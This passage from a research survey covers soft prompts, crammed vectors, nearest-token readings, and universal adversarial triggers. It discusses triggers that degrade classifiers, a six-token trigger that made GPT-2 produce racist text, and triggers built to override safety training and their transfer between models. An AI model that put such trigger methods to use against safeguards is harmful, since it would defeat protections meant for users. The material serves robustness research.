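These texts, like the news sentences in Jiang and Haghtalab's demonstration, do not count as members of the reachable set. Here two vectors determine the whole text, whereas that demonstration used one vector per token.

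### What the vector does to other tasks

If a crammed vector conveyed a passage's content to the model, placing the vector before that passage should not hurt the model's performance. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday scene, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They crammed the beginning of each item into a vector and put the vector before the original text, which the model could still read in full.

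Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives 25%. Pythia-1.4B's accuracy fell less, from 44.0% to 37.6% on HellaSwag and from 53.1% to 49.1% on ARC-Easy. These scores include only items whose text the vector reproduced without error under teacher forcing, so imperfect cramming did not cause the drops.

With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, without a vector and 62.7% with a random one, so an unfamiliar vector is not enough to cause a large drop. When a crammed vector replaced the examples, the score was 48.1%. The experiment did not include a run with neither examples nor a vector, so it is unclear whether the crammed vector made the score worse than it would have been without either.

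When the vector stood for both the examples and the question, the score fell to 0%, and none of the outputs contained a valid answer. Tarasov and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of the model's abilities. But cramming may have worked as intended, because a vector with no text after it should make the model reproduce the examples from the beginning rather than answer the question.

To locate the harm on HellaSwag, they blocked attention to the vector in selected layers. The vector received 20–60% of the attention in some layers, but blocking it in the late layers, where it received the most, changed almost nothing. Blocking it in the first few layers restored accuracy to the level without a vector, but reproduction failed. When they blocked layers from the last one backwards, accuracy recovered only once they reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B behaved the same way.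 The vector therefore disrupts the reading of the text that follows in the same early layers where it has the effects that reproduction needs.

### Steering or meaning

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming can work by "brittle steering" without giving the model any content it can use. Sastre and Rosá's experience fits this, since they could not get an unmodified model to use the stored information for anything except reproducing the text.

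As a control, Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the transformer layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones and kept only the trained embeddings and output layer. With the same search, a single vector still made this model reproduce 148 tokens, 44% of the trained model's 335. Random layers have no understanding of text, so a good part of the capacity doesn't require it. The information gain was higher than for the trained model, 4,396 bits against 1,208, because a model that predicts badly has more uncertainty to remove, so comparing different models by information gain can be very misleading.

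Some evidence, however, suggests that the vectors correlate with a text's meaning. Mezentsev and Oseledets had a model write several continuations of the same context and found a vector for each. These vectors lay closer together than vectors for continuations of different contexts, even when the texts were equally similar, so they must reflect something beyond the wording. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, searched for vectors for paraphrases of the same text. In two-dimensional plots, the repeated vector m grouped paraphrases more clearly than e did. Neither result shows that the model can use this information, because a vector can correlate with a text's meaning even if the model only uses it to recite the text.

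Tarasov and colleagues also let SmolLM2-1.7B continue writing after it had reproduced a crammed passage of 32 tokens. An AI judge rated 8 of the 16 continuations coherent and 10 relevant. But by then the passage was part of the model's own output, so the model could have continued from the words without using the vector.

A better test would place the vector before a question about the passage and prevent the model from reciting the passage first. The controls would use the same question with no vector and with a vector for a different passage. If an unmodified model answered much better with the right vector than in either control, the steering explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

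The closest result so far is from *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), which used the same kind of reproduction loss to write a text into a few vectors in at most five gradient steps. The model then answered questions about short stories and passages from the vectors alone. However, *GradMem* first trained both the model's weights and the vectors' starting values for this purpose. Vectors found by reproduction can therefore carry usable content, but this has been shown only for a model trained to use such vectors.

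Many different vectors reproduce the same text, so it is an open question whether an ordinary frozen model could use some other vector to answer questions. Tarasov and colleagues compared solutions reached from the same starting point with different learning rates, and found that they were about one and a half times as far from each other as from that starting point. The loss rewards only reproduction, so the search does not favor vectors that are also useful for answering questions.

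Bondarenko and colleagues show that the choice of vector can be influenced. Reproduction got much worse when they forced the vector e towards an ordinary sentence embedding, which represents a text's meaning, but not when they required only that similar texts get similar vectors. To find out whether one vector can both reproduce a text and let an unmodified model answer questions about it, a researcher would have to include correct answers in the loss, then test the vector on questions that the search had not used.

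## How far tuned prompts lie from ordinary text

Nobody can type a soft prompt, such as a crammed vector, but some typed text might have the same effect. One way to investigate this is to measure how far soft prompts lie from the embeddings of real tokens.

### The angle to the nearest token

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

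Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for soft prompts made from speech in *Are All Models Multimodal?*. They connected a frozen speech encoder, which turns a recording into a series of vectors, to a frozen language model. They trained only an adapter, a single matrix with a normalisation on either side, which turned each frame of audio into one input vector for the language model. The language model then transcribed the speech. The best adapter had a word error rate of 2.98% on clear recordings.

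The median cosine between these vectors and their nearest token embeddings was between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the model, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for real tokens and their nearest neighbours. In Gemma-2-2B, no speech vector had a cosine above 0.189 with any of 163,983 tokens. By a rough calculation, a random vector in that model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of a little under 0.1 with the nearest of that many randomly oriented tokens. The speech vectors are therefore only slightly closer to real tokens than random vectors would be.

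Unlike directly tuned prompts, adapter outputs can't move independently, because training adjusts a single matrix for all recordings. In Gemma-2-2B, they span at most 417 or 769 dimensions, depending on the encoder. An adapter may therefore be unable to put a vector on a given token even if that would lower the loss. Directly tuned vectors can be placed on any token, but they don't always end up on one. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes four vectors tuned to make Gemma 3 4B behave as if it had read "Be concise." The nearest tokens included "London" and a Korean word for "became", with cosines around 0.09, about what a random direction would give.

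Other tuned prompts stay near their starting point. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tuned one to three vectors for finding objects in images, starting from the embedding of a space character. After training, the nearest text tokens were still close to those at the start. Lester and colleagues likewise started from labels and often found them among the nearest tokens after training. The distance from ordinary text therefore depends partly on how the search is run. A random start is already far from every token, and the usual loss does not pull the vectors back.

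In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and they warn that direct comparisons may mislead. But a soft prompt can lie far from ordinary text and still have an effect that text could also produce. The "Be concise" vectors lie far from the embeddings of those two words, yet they removed 97% of the KL divergence between the model without the instruction and the model with it. The two words remove all of that divergence by definition.

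A vector can also fail as input even when it is close to a token. Kielian and colleagues also fitted linear maps from one model's embedding space to another's, using tokens that both models share. These maps work well for words. When they replaced the shared tokens' embeddings in Gemma-3-4B with mapped ones from Qwen3-4B, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 78.7% to 77.5%. Maps fitted on tokens or text failed for speech vectors, with a word error rate of at least 50% in all 628,167 attempted transcripts. Some of these maps gave the vectors cosine similarities of 0.42 to 0.63 with the nearest token, as close as real tokens are to each other, but the transcripts were still useless. A finding about how a model handles token embeddings may therefore not hold for its soft prompts.

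The difference can persist inside the model. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal activations from a small number of recognisable features. At a middle layer, the autoencoder's reconstruction error for the "Be concise" vectors was about 50 times its error for random tokens, so the tuned vectors moved the model further from its normal operation than gibberish did. A prompt tuned to make the model answer in Spanish was much less unusual, so the effect varies with the target.

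### Reading the nearest tokens

A simple way to put a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with its nearest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can mislead by building soft prompts that solve one task while their nearest tokens spell out a text of the researchers' choosing. They added a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + γ × (squared distance from the chosen text's embeddings) / (number of vectors)

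The weight γ controls how strongly training keeps the prompt vectors close to a chosen text. With γ = 0, the method is ordinary prompt tuning. With a large γ, the vectors stay on the chosen text and do the task badly. The experiments used γ = 0.01 and started each search from the chosen text. They tested 62 texts, a mix of instructions for other tasks and random sentences, on five kinds of text classification with GPT-2 Large.

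On film reviews, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, and 98.1% of the words matched the chosen text. On four of the five datasets, the overlap was at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was at most about 2%. On the fifth, in which questions are classified by type of answer, the overlap was 86% and the loss was 2.3%. One prompt classified news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. The loss of accuracy averaged about 1.5% whether the chosen text correctly described the task or was irrelevant to it.

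This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest token, which Khashabi and colleagues define as the one with the highest dot product. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), then (1, 0), (5, 4.9) and (2, −30) all map to "cat", but the model receives very different inputs. Longer prompts make this easier. The overlap stayed below 60% with four vectors but was nearly complete with 14 or more. Larger models also lost less accuracy, with a drop of 0.2% in the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% in the smallest.

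The experiment proves that the nearest tokens need not describe what a prompt does, but not that they never do, since the extra term was added to produce a mismatch. Some traces of the task still appeared in the nearest tokens. In one prompt for rating films, the chosen sentence ended in "passive sheep", but the nearest tokens read "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the labels.

The nearest neighbours of a soft prompt's vectors are sometimes pieces of images rather than vocabulary tokens. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* removed the object's name from the request, so that the soft prompt had to stand in for it, and the vectors then lay closest to pieces of images that showed the object.

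### Translating a soft prompt into text

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, read the prompt from the model's internal representations instead. Their method, InSPEcT, inserts these representations into a second prompt that asks for a description. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that InSPEcT depends heavily on which layers one copies from and to, and that most choices give nonsense.

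They instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate soft prompts into written task instructions. They had first tuned these soft prompts on the frozen original model, one prompt of 20 vectors for each language task. They used 539 tasks to train the translator, with ten paraphrases of each instruction, and kept 96 for testing.

They tested a translation by giving it to the original model as an ordinary prompt and scoring the model's answers against the correct ones with ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. They drew ten translations per task and kept the one that did best on the training examples. The translations averaged 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score of about 0.7. InSPEcT reached 13% of the soft prompts' score.

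The original human-written instructions scored only 0.236 on the training tasks, so even a perfect translation into an instruction would probably have scored far below 0.7. A soft prompt tuned on 450 examples can also convey things that an instruction leaves out, such as the exact form of the answers. The scores therefore don't show that the translator recovered only a third of what the soft prompts contained.

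Some translations were wrong. For a soft prompt for rating films on five levels, the translator produced instructions for sorting messages into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". In other cases, it got the task roughly right but invented details. For a task about whether one sentence could explain another, it described judging explanations for a "plot hole". About 84% of the translations performed at least as well as a generic prompt that gave no information about the task, so most contained something useful. They also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a model from another company, as one would expect of ordinary text.

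How a soft prompt is trained affects how well it can be put into words. When the creator of the "Be concise" vectors asked Gemma what they meant, one answer was "Rewrite." In the next version, the creator trained the vectors inside sentence frames such as "Be ___." and "You should ___." Gemma then answered "Be concise.", and the vectors matched the target slightly better, removing 99% of the divergence. For a literary style created by altering the model's activations, however, the frames reduced the share of divergence removed from 76% to 66%. One description of that style was "Emulate J.G. Ballard", a fair guess, but another was the invented "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer".

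### What readability costs

A hard search can also be made to favour readable text from the start. In FluentPrompt, Shi and colleagues add a fluency term to the loss of their projection method:

loss = −(1 − λ) log P(label | prompt, text) − λ log P(prompt)

A larger λ puts more weight on how probable the prompt is as text. For film reviews, a five-token search without the λ term gave gibberish with a perplexity above a million and an accuracy of 87.6%. With the term, the search found the prompt 'Kubrick, "The Shining', which had a perplexity of 13 and an accuracy of 87.5%. On product reviews and news, the best readable prompts did slightly better than the gibberish.

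With ten-token prompts, adding a small fluency term to the training objective raised average accuracy on all three datasets. On product reviews, it rose from 75.3% to 86.4%. An added term can't improve the best achievable fit to the training examples, so it must have helped the search or reduced overfitting. The prompts were still far from fluent. The reported log-perplexity of 9.86 for film reviews corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000.

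Even when a prompt is readable, it may not be clear why it works. None of the prompts that Shi and colleagues found stated the task. "Mascara", followed by two line breaks, was a good prompt for product reviews. The researchers found that effective prompts tend to be on the right topic and to correct the model's bias toward some labels. A negative word such as "disappointing" can offset a tendency to answer "positive".

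Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied a case where they already knew a readable solution. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They searched for the instruction that made these continuations most probable. In theory, the original instruction has the lowest expected loss, provided the samples come from the model's full distribution.

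Their own method, SALVE, tunes a soft prompt and asks the model to reply with its system prompt. It builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the four versions with the lowest loss on the number sequences. The table compares it with two hard searches, each with and without a fluency penalty, over 20 runs:

| Prompt | Loss on new sequences | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | not applicable |
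| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 |
| GBDA with fluency penalty | 0.558 | 0 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 0.470 | 0 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient with fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | not applicable |

The fluency penalty removed most of the benefit of greedy coordinate gradient and made GBDA worse than no prompt. The best prompt in the table is plain English, so readable prompts can work well here, but the penalty made a good prompt harder to find. Translating a soft prompt worked better, though not reliably. In another experiment, which used data selected to make a model flatter its users, one recovered prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by unrelated text about carbohydrates.

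Sometimes no known text does as well as the soft prompt. On the object-finding task, soft prompts scored 14.2 out of 100, compared with 12.5 for the best text prompt found by search and 11.3 for handwritten instructions. The text prompts found by search were hundreds or thousands of tokens long, while the soft prompts had at most three vectors. The searches did not use gradients, so they may have missed a better text.

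### From a soft prompt to a typed one

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes using tuned soft prompts to measure how far a model is from a target behaviour. Bailey and colleagues object that such prompts exploit the model, and the paper replies that exploiting it in every available way is the aim. This is reasonable when the question is how much a model could do under any input. If thorough soft searches all fail, typed prompts of the same length will probably fail too, since each of them is also a soft prompt. A longer text may still succeed, so a failed search over three vectors does not rule out success with a page of instructions.

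A successful soft prompt does not show whether any text would work, however close its vectors lie to real tokens. Showing that requires a text that works without the soft prompt, on examples not used in the search. Such a text shows that a typed prompt can work, even if its wording is strange or describes some other task, but it does not show how much better another text might be. In the number-sequence experiment, the best hard-prompt search stopped at a loss of 0.452, although four short English sentences reach 0.410.

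## Universal triggers as tests of models and datasets

A universal trigger, which has to work on every input, is harder to find than a separate prompt for each. Suppose the inputs are three favourable film reviews, and the aim is to make a classifier label them negative:

| Trigger | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | negative | positive | positive | 33% |
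| B | positive | negative | positive | 33% |
| C | positive | negative | negative | 67% |

Trigger A works on review 1 and trigger C works on the other two, so the label "negative" is reachable for every review, but no single trigger works on all three.

A trigger for one review can exploit that review's wording, for instance by reversing the sense of its opening phrase, but a trigger that works on thousands of reviews has to exploit a general tendency of the model. The idea of a universal trigger comes from image recognition. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, barely visible pattern could make a classifier mislabel most natural images.

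### The 2019 experiments

Wallace and colleagues looked for the trigger t that minimises the average loss over a batch of inputs x:

average over x of L(target, f(t + x)),

where f is the model and t + x is the input with the trigger in front. For classifiers, they searched on the development part of each dataset and measured success on the test part, so a trigger could not succeed by fitting the test inputs. For film reviews, they also barred words that express an opinion, such as "amazing". "Zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on favourable reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

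The effect was larger on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers put a single word in front of the hypothesis. With "championship", average accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The table gives averages over three models:

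| Correct label | Accuracy without trigger | Word added | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.94% | nobody | 0.23% |
| Entailment | 89.94% | championship | 0.55% |
| Neutral | 82.46% | nobody | 7.53% |
| Contradiction | 85.43% | joyously | 68.30% |

Triggers reduced accuracy much less on contradiction pairs. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot increase this overlap for a particular pair, so it cannot exploit this tendency.

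In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model answers a question by marking a few words in a paragraph. The trigger was placed before every paragraph and contained a chosen answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions. The model gave that answer to 46.7% of the "where" questions, compared with 16.9% when only "new york" was placed before the paragraph, so the other words in the trigger mattered too. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the same trigger raised the rate to 49.2%.

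A six-token trigger led the smallest GPT-2 to produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. One word of the trigger, used alone, did so in 2 of 100. The search for triggers worked about as well when it optimised the trigger without the users' texts, which suggests that the trigger's effect hardly depended on what followed it.

### Tracing a trigger to the dataset

"Nobody" works on SNLI because of how the dataset came about. People wrote the hypotheses to order, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. A model can then score well by learning that "nobody" goes with contradiction, without comparing the two sentences. To check for such shortcuts, Wallace and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every word with every label:

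PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

If a third of all pairs are contradictions but 90% of the pairs with a certain word are, the PMI between that word and contradiction is log₂(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1.4 bits. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of zero. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset, and most of the other triggers also ranked near the top for their target label. One exception was "conspicuous", which ranked above only 22% of words for entailment.

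The researchers then reversed the test by using the words with the highest PMI for contradiction as triggers, without any search. "No" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, and "tv" to 1.45%. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because it shows that the shortcut is enough to produce the failure.

In the same test on SQuAD, the best of 20 triggers built from high-PMI words succeeded on 19.9% of "where" questions, barely more than "new york" alone, so word associations do not explain the 46.7% success rate. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" worked every time. A partial explanation is that the model apparently selects text of the type the question word calls for, and the trigger contains such text.

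Some triggers point to a model's pretraining data. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) reports triggers found on RoBERTa, such as "Email Cancel Send", and attributes them to unclean training data. On six classification datasets, three-word triggers succeeded in 19–46% of cases, compared with 4–21% for three random words. The random-word control is essential because any odd text at the start of an input can change some predictions.

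Interpreting a trigger word by word can mislead because some of its tokens may not affect the output. *Evil twins are not that evil* tested ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular sentence. About a fifth of the tokens could be removed without changing the output. Removing the last token almost always changed it, and that token often formed a common word pair with the first word of the output. Before interpreting a trigger, it is therefore sensible to remove the tokens that have no effect.

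A trigger can also change the correct answer. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, warn that triggers for tasks such as fact checking often invert the meaning of the text. If "nobody" is added before a hypothesis, "contradiction" may be a reasonable label. "Sad" mostly turned entailment into neutral, which may also be right if the premise does not mention sadness. The near-zero accuracies on SNLI therefore overstate the models' errors. Changes in meaning do not explain the whole drop, though, because "tv" negates nothing and lowered accuracy almost as much as "nobody".

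### Do triggers transfer between models?

"Universal" is ambiguous, because a trigger that works on all inputs to one model may fail on another. In early work, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using two of their three SNLI models, and the triggers lowered the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs just as much. Their GPT-2 trigger also worked on a version three times the size, where 58 of 100 samples were explicitly racist. Transfer was less consistent on SQuAD. The "where" trigger succeeded in only 5.9% of cases on one other model, and in 30.7% after a search on two models at once.

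Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, measured transfer on a neutral task with 15 models. They used AutoPrompt to find a five-token prompt for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth. Each prompt had to work for every subject of its relation. The table gives the share of facts that a model completed correctly:

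| Model tested | Prompts from BERT-base | Prompts from GPT-2 Medium | Prompts from T5-large | Prompts from BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (fills in blanks) | 50.1% | 18.0% | 20.8% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium (continues text) | 14.4% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| T5-large (reads a text, then writes one) | 32.3% | 28.9% | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Average over 15 models | 26.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 29.5% |

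Accuracy usually fell most between models of different types. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9%, so on average even BERT-base's prompts did no better than that. In the last column, BERT-base proposed the candidate tokens and T5-large chose among them. This helped, but when T5-large proposed and GPT-2 Medium chose, the average was only 16.0%.

Studies disagree on whether prompts transfer better to larger or to smaller models. *RLPrompt* (2022) found that prompts from small models did as well or better on large ones, while prompts from large models did much worse on small ones. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their evil twins. The studies may conflict because they used different measures. *RLPrompt* measured task performance, which can be higher on a larger model simply because that model is better at the task. Melamed and colleagues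 measured how closely a prompt reproduced the effect of another prompt, where a more capable model has no such advantage.

Prompts seem to transfer more easily when they amount to a recognisable request. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for suffixes that make small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models answer in German. The search optimised one suffix over many prompts, targeting the internal activations that go with German answers. Akar reports that the suffixes transferred well to new prompts and other models. In one variant, another model rewrote the suffix as readable text midway through the search. A suffix that asks for German, even clumsily, should work on any model that follows instructions.

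The strongest claims about transfer concerned triggers meant to override safety training. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested them on 13 open models. Results depended on how developers had trained the models to refuse requests:

- Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. On these models, triggers from elsewhere had almost no effect, and triggers did not even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Triggers optimised directly on the 13B version raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.
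- Fine-tuning on example answers gave much weaker protection. Triggers found on such models usually worked on new requests too, including requests from other domains.

The triggers for fine-tuned models thus generalized fairly well across inputs but not across models. Meade and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable triggers exist. Many of their searches on the more robust models had achieved nothing when the 24-hour limit ran out, so some of the apparent robustness may be due to the limits of the search. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title and calls the triggers "not consistently transferable".

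A prompt may also fail to transfer between tasks on the same model. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested prompts that are irrelevant to the task but still steer a model towards good answers. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with a prompt chosen on that set, and 84.8% with one chosen on harder mathematics. It solved only 14.2% with a prompt chosen on medical exam questions. However, prompts chosen for several benchmarks together were often competitive with those chosen for one.

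### Triggers that sound natural

A filter can catch the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" because its words are rare. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, therefore searched among plausible phrases. They used a network that turns a random vector into a sentence, and adjusted the vector to raise the classifier's loss. They kept the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point because the network produces nonsense from unusual vectors. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the trigger with the best balance of strength and fluency.

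The natural triggers were somewhat weaker than those from the 2019 method. Eight-word natural triggers lowered accuracy on favourable film reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%, compared with 15.5% for the older method. On unfavourable reviews, they lowered it from 82.6% to 8.6%, compared with 2.9% for the older method. One natural trigger was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". People judged 44% of texts with natural triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of those with the older triggers and 83% of those with none. The natural triggers also transferred from an LSTM, an older type of network, to BERT, where they lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on favourable reviews and 51 on unfavourable ones.

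Natural-sounding prompts may transfer better between models. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) found that prompts optimised on GPT-2 Large with a fluency constraint worked better on other models than prompts optimised without it. A plausible reason is that models handle ordinary language similarly but differ in how they handle gibberish.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, kept the 2019 search but penalised improbable phrases and allowed only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They report that accuracy on favourable reviews fell from 91% to 4%. But one of their triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues barred such words for good reason, since a review that opens this way is arguably negative. Even "bad bad bad", a trigger written by hand, reduced accuracy to 38%.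 The result is therefore weak evidence of hidden weaknesses in the classifier.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried to repair the classifier. They generated triggers against the current model, added them to the start of the training reviews, retrained the model and repeated this 100 times. Accuracy on unfavourable reviews with triggers rose from 3% to 49%, so the model still misjudged about half of them. Accuracy on the original reviews changed little, from 82% to 84%. The model may have learned only to discount praise at the start of a review, so a fair test would use triggers of another kind or in another position.

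### What a robustness score measures

A model's true robustness to triggers of a given length is its accuracy when the most damaging trigger of that length is added to every input. A search tries only some triggers, so the lowest accuracy it finds is an upper bound on the true robustness. If one search finds a trigger that leaves 70% accuracy and a later one finds a trigger of the same length that leaves 45%, the model's robustness was at most 45% all along.

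Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, show how large this effect can be. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on nine ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge. The table gives the average change in score:

| Method | Position of the added text | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | before the question | +0.4 |
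| Greedy coordinate gradient | after the question | −24.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | before the question | −25.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | after the question | −40.2 |

Someone who had used only the 2019 method would have concluded that triggers do not affect these models. But each method kept its own objective, so the comparison does not isolate search strength. Greedy coordinate gradient's objective was not to lower benchmark scores, and the 2019 search might do better with a different loss.

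Wu and colleagues' own objective does not mention any benchmark. For an instruction x, they record the token y with which the model would most probably begin its answer, and score a phrase z by

log p(y | x) − log p(y | x + z).

If z lowers the probability of y from 0.8 to 0.01, the score is ln 80, or about 4.4. A second model is trained to generate phrases with high scores. For each tested model, the researchers keep the phrase that scores highest on the instruction it was generated for and add it unchanged to every benchmark question. Although they chose each phrase for its effect on one instruction, the phrases lowered the benchmark score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, which is good evidence that they work by triggering general tendencies in the models.

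A model may still be able to solve the problems when a trigger lowers its score. In 19 of 24 model-trigger pairs, at least 70% of the new failures fell into one group of similar outputs. A model would produce this pattern if it responded to the added phrase instead of the question, or answered in the wrong format.

Researchers cannot rank models by trigger scores from different years or searches. A fair comparison requires running the same search on each model, with the same trigger length, position and computing time, and retesting the older models whenever a stronger search appears. Even then, one model may look more robust only because its loss is harder for that search to reduce.

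## Tuned prompts as tests of what a model knows

When a tuned prompt makes a model output a fact, the fact may come from the model's weights, from the prompt, or from patterns in the examples used to tune it. Only a fact from the weights counts as the model's knowledge. Researchers first met this problem when they used prompts to count the facts stored in a model, and later when they audited models that had supposedly forgotten something.

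### Counting facts with fill-in-the-blank prompts

LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, contains up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. LAMA gives BERT, a model that fills in blanks, the prompt "Dante was born in" followed by a blank, and counts the fact as known if BERT ranks "Florence" first. With one handwritten prompt per relation, BERT got 31.1% of the facts right.

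In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a model may fail to give a fact it knows because the prompt is poorly worded, so any one prompt gives only a lower bound on its knowledge. They raised the score to 39.6% by improving the prompts and combining the answers from different ones. Shin and colleagues then ran AutoPrompt on up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in the test, and reached 43.3%. They concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated.

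AutoPrompt barred proper nouns and every answer in the training facts from its prompts, so that the prompts would not contain common answers. A prompt could still lead BERT to give the same answer every time. With AutoPrompt's prompt for the relation "position held", "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", BERT answered "bishop" for every subject in the test.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked how many of LAMA's facts one could get right without knowing any of them. They fitted two simple classifiers to AutoPrompt's training facts. The first always gave the most common answer for the relation and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The second also linked words in the subject's name to answers and scored 24.6%, because it learned, for example, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

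To see whether prompts exploit such patterns too, they tuned prompts on BERT and on a copy with random weights, which cannot contain any facts. These are the shares of facts that each method got right, on a slightly reduced test set:

| Method | BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 30.6% | not applicable |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Soft prompts | 50.8% | 19.9% |
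| Fine-tuning | 51.9% | 19.8% |

Soft prompts "recovered" a fifth of the facts from a random model that had learned none of them, mostly by making it give the most common answer. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random model, but this does not show that its prompts avoid the problem. On the real BERT, they produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. AutoPrompt's search may have failed on the random model, and a control model is useful only if the search works on it.

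Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't properly correct the soft prompts' score. The difference could be too low, because BERT may have learned some of the facts that the control got right by guessing. It could also be too high, because BERT may be easier to steer towards common answers than a random model.

Individual relations show the problem more clearly:

| Relation | Handwritten prompt | Soft prompt | Soft prompt, random weights |
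|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| Position played on a team | 0.5% | 44.0% | 41.7% |

The large gains from tuning were on relations with one dominant answer. For example, Antarctica is the correct continent in 72% of cases. Tuning did not help on relations without a dominant answer, and it made the result for capitals worse.

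Zhong and colleagues also split LAMA into 10,546 "easy" facts and 23,493 "hard" ones. A fact counted as easy if at least one of three models fitted only to the training facts got it right. Handwritten prompts scored 41.5% on the easy facts and 24.3% on the hard ones, AutoPrompt scored 68.2% and 26.7%, and soft prompts scored 75.6% and 33.0%. Most of AutoPrompt's gain may therefore come from patterns in the training facts rather than from what the model knows. Soft prompts do seem to bring out some facts that handwritten prompts miss, but this is not certain, because the hard facts may follow patterns that none of the three models found.

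Shin and colleagues used a different kind of control in a reading test. They put a sentence stating the fact in front of the prompt, and BERT completed 90.7% of the facts. Then they replaced the true object in the sentence with a random one, such as "Yokohama" with "Yorkshire", and counted the new object as correct. The text and the weights now gave different answers, so the output showed which of them the model had used. The accuracy of a system trained to extract relations from text hardly changed, but BERT's fell to 56.4%, so BERT had evidently taken many of its answers from its weights.

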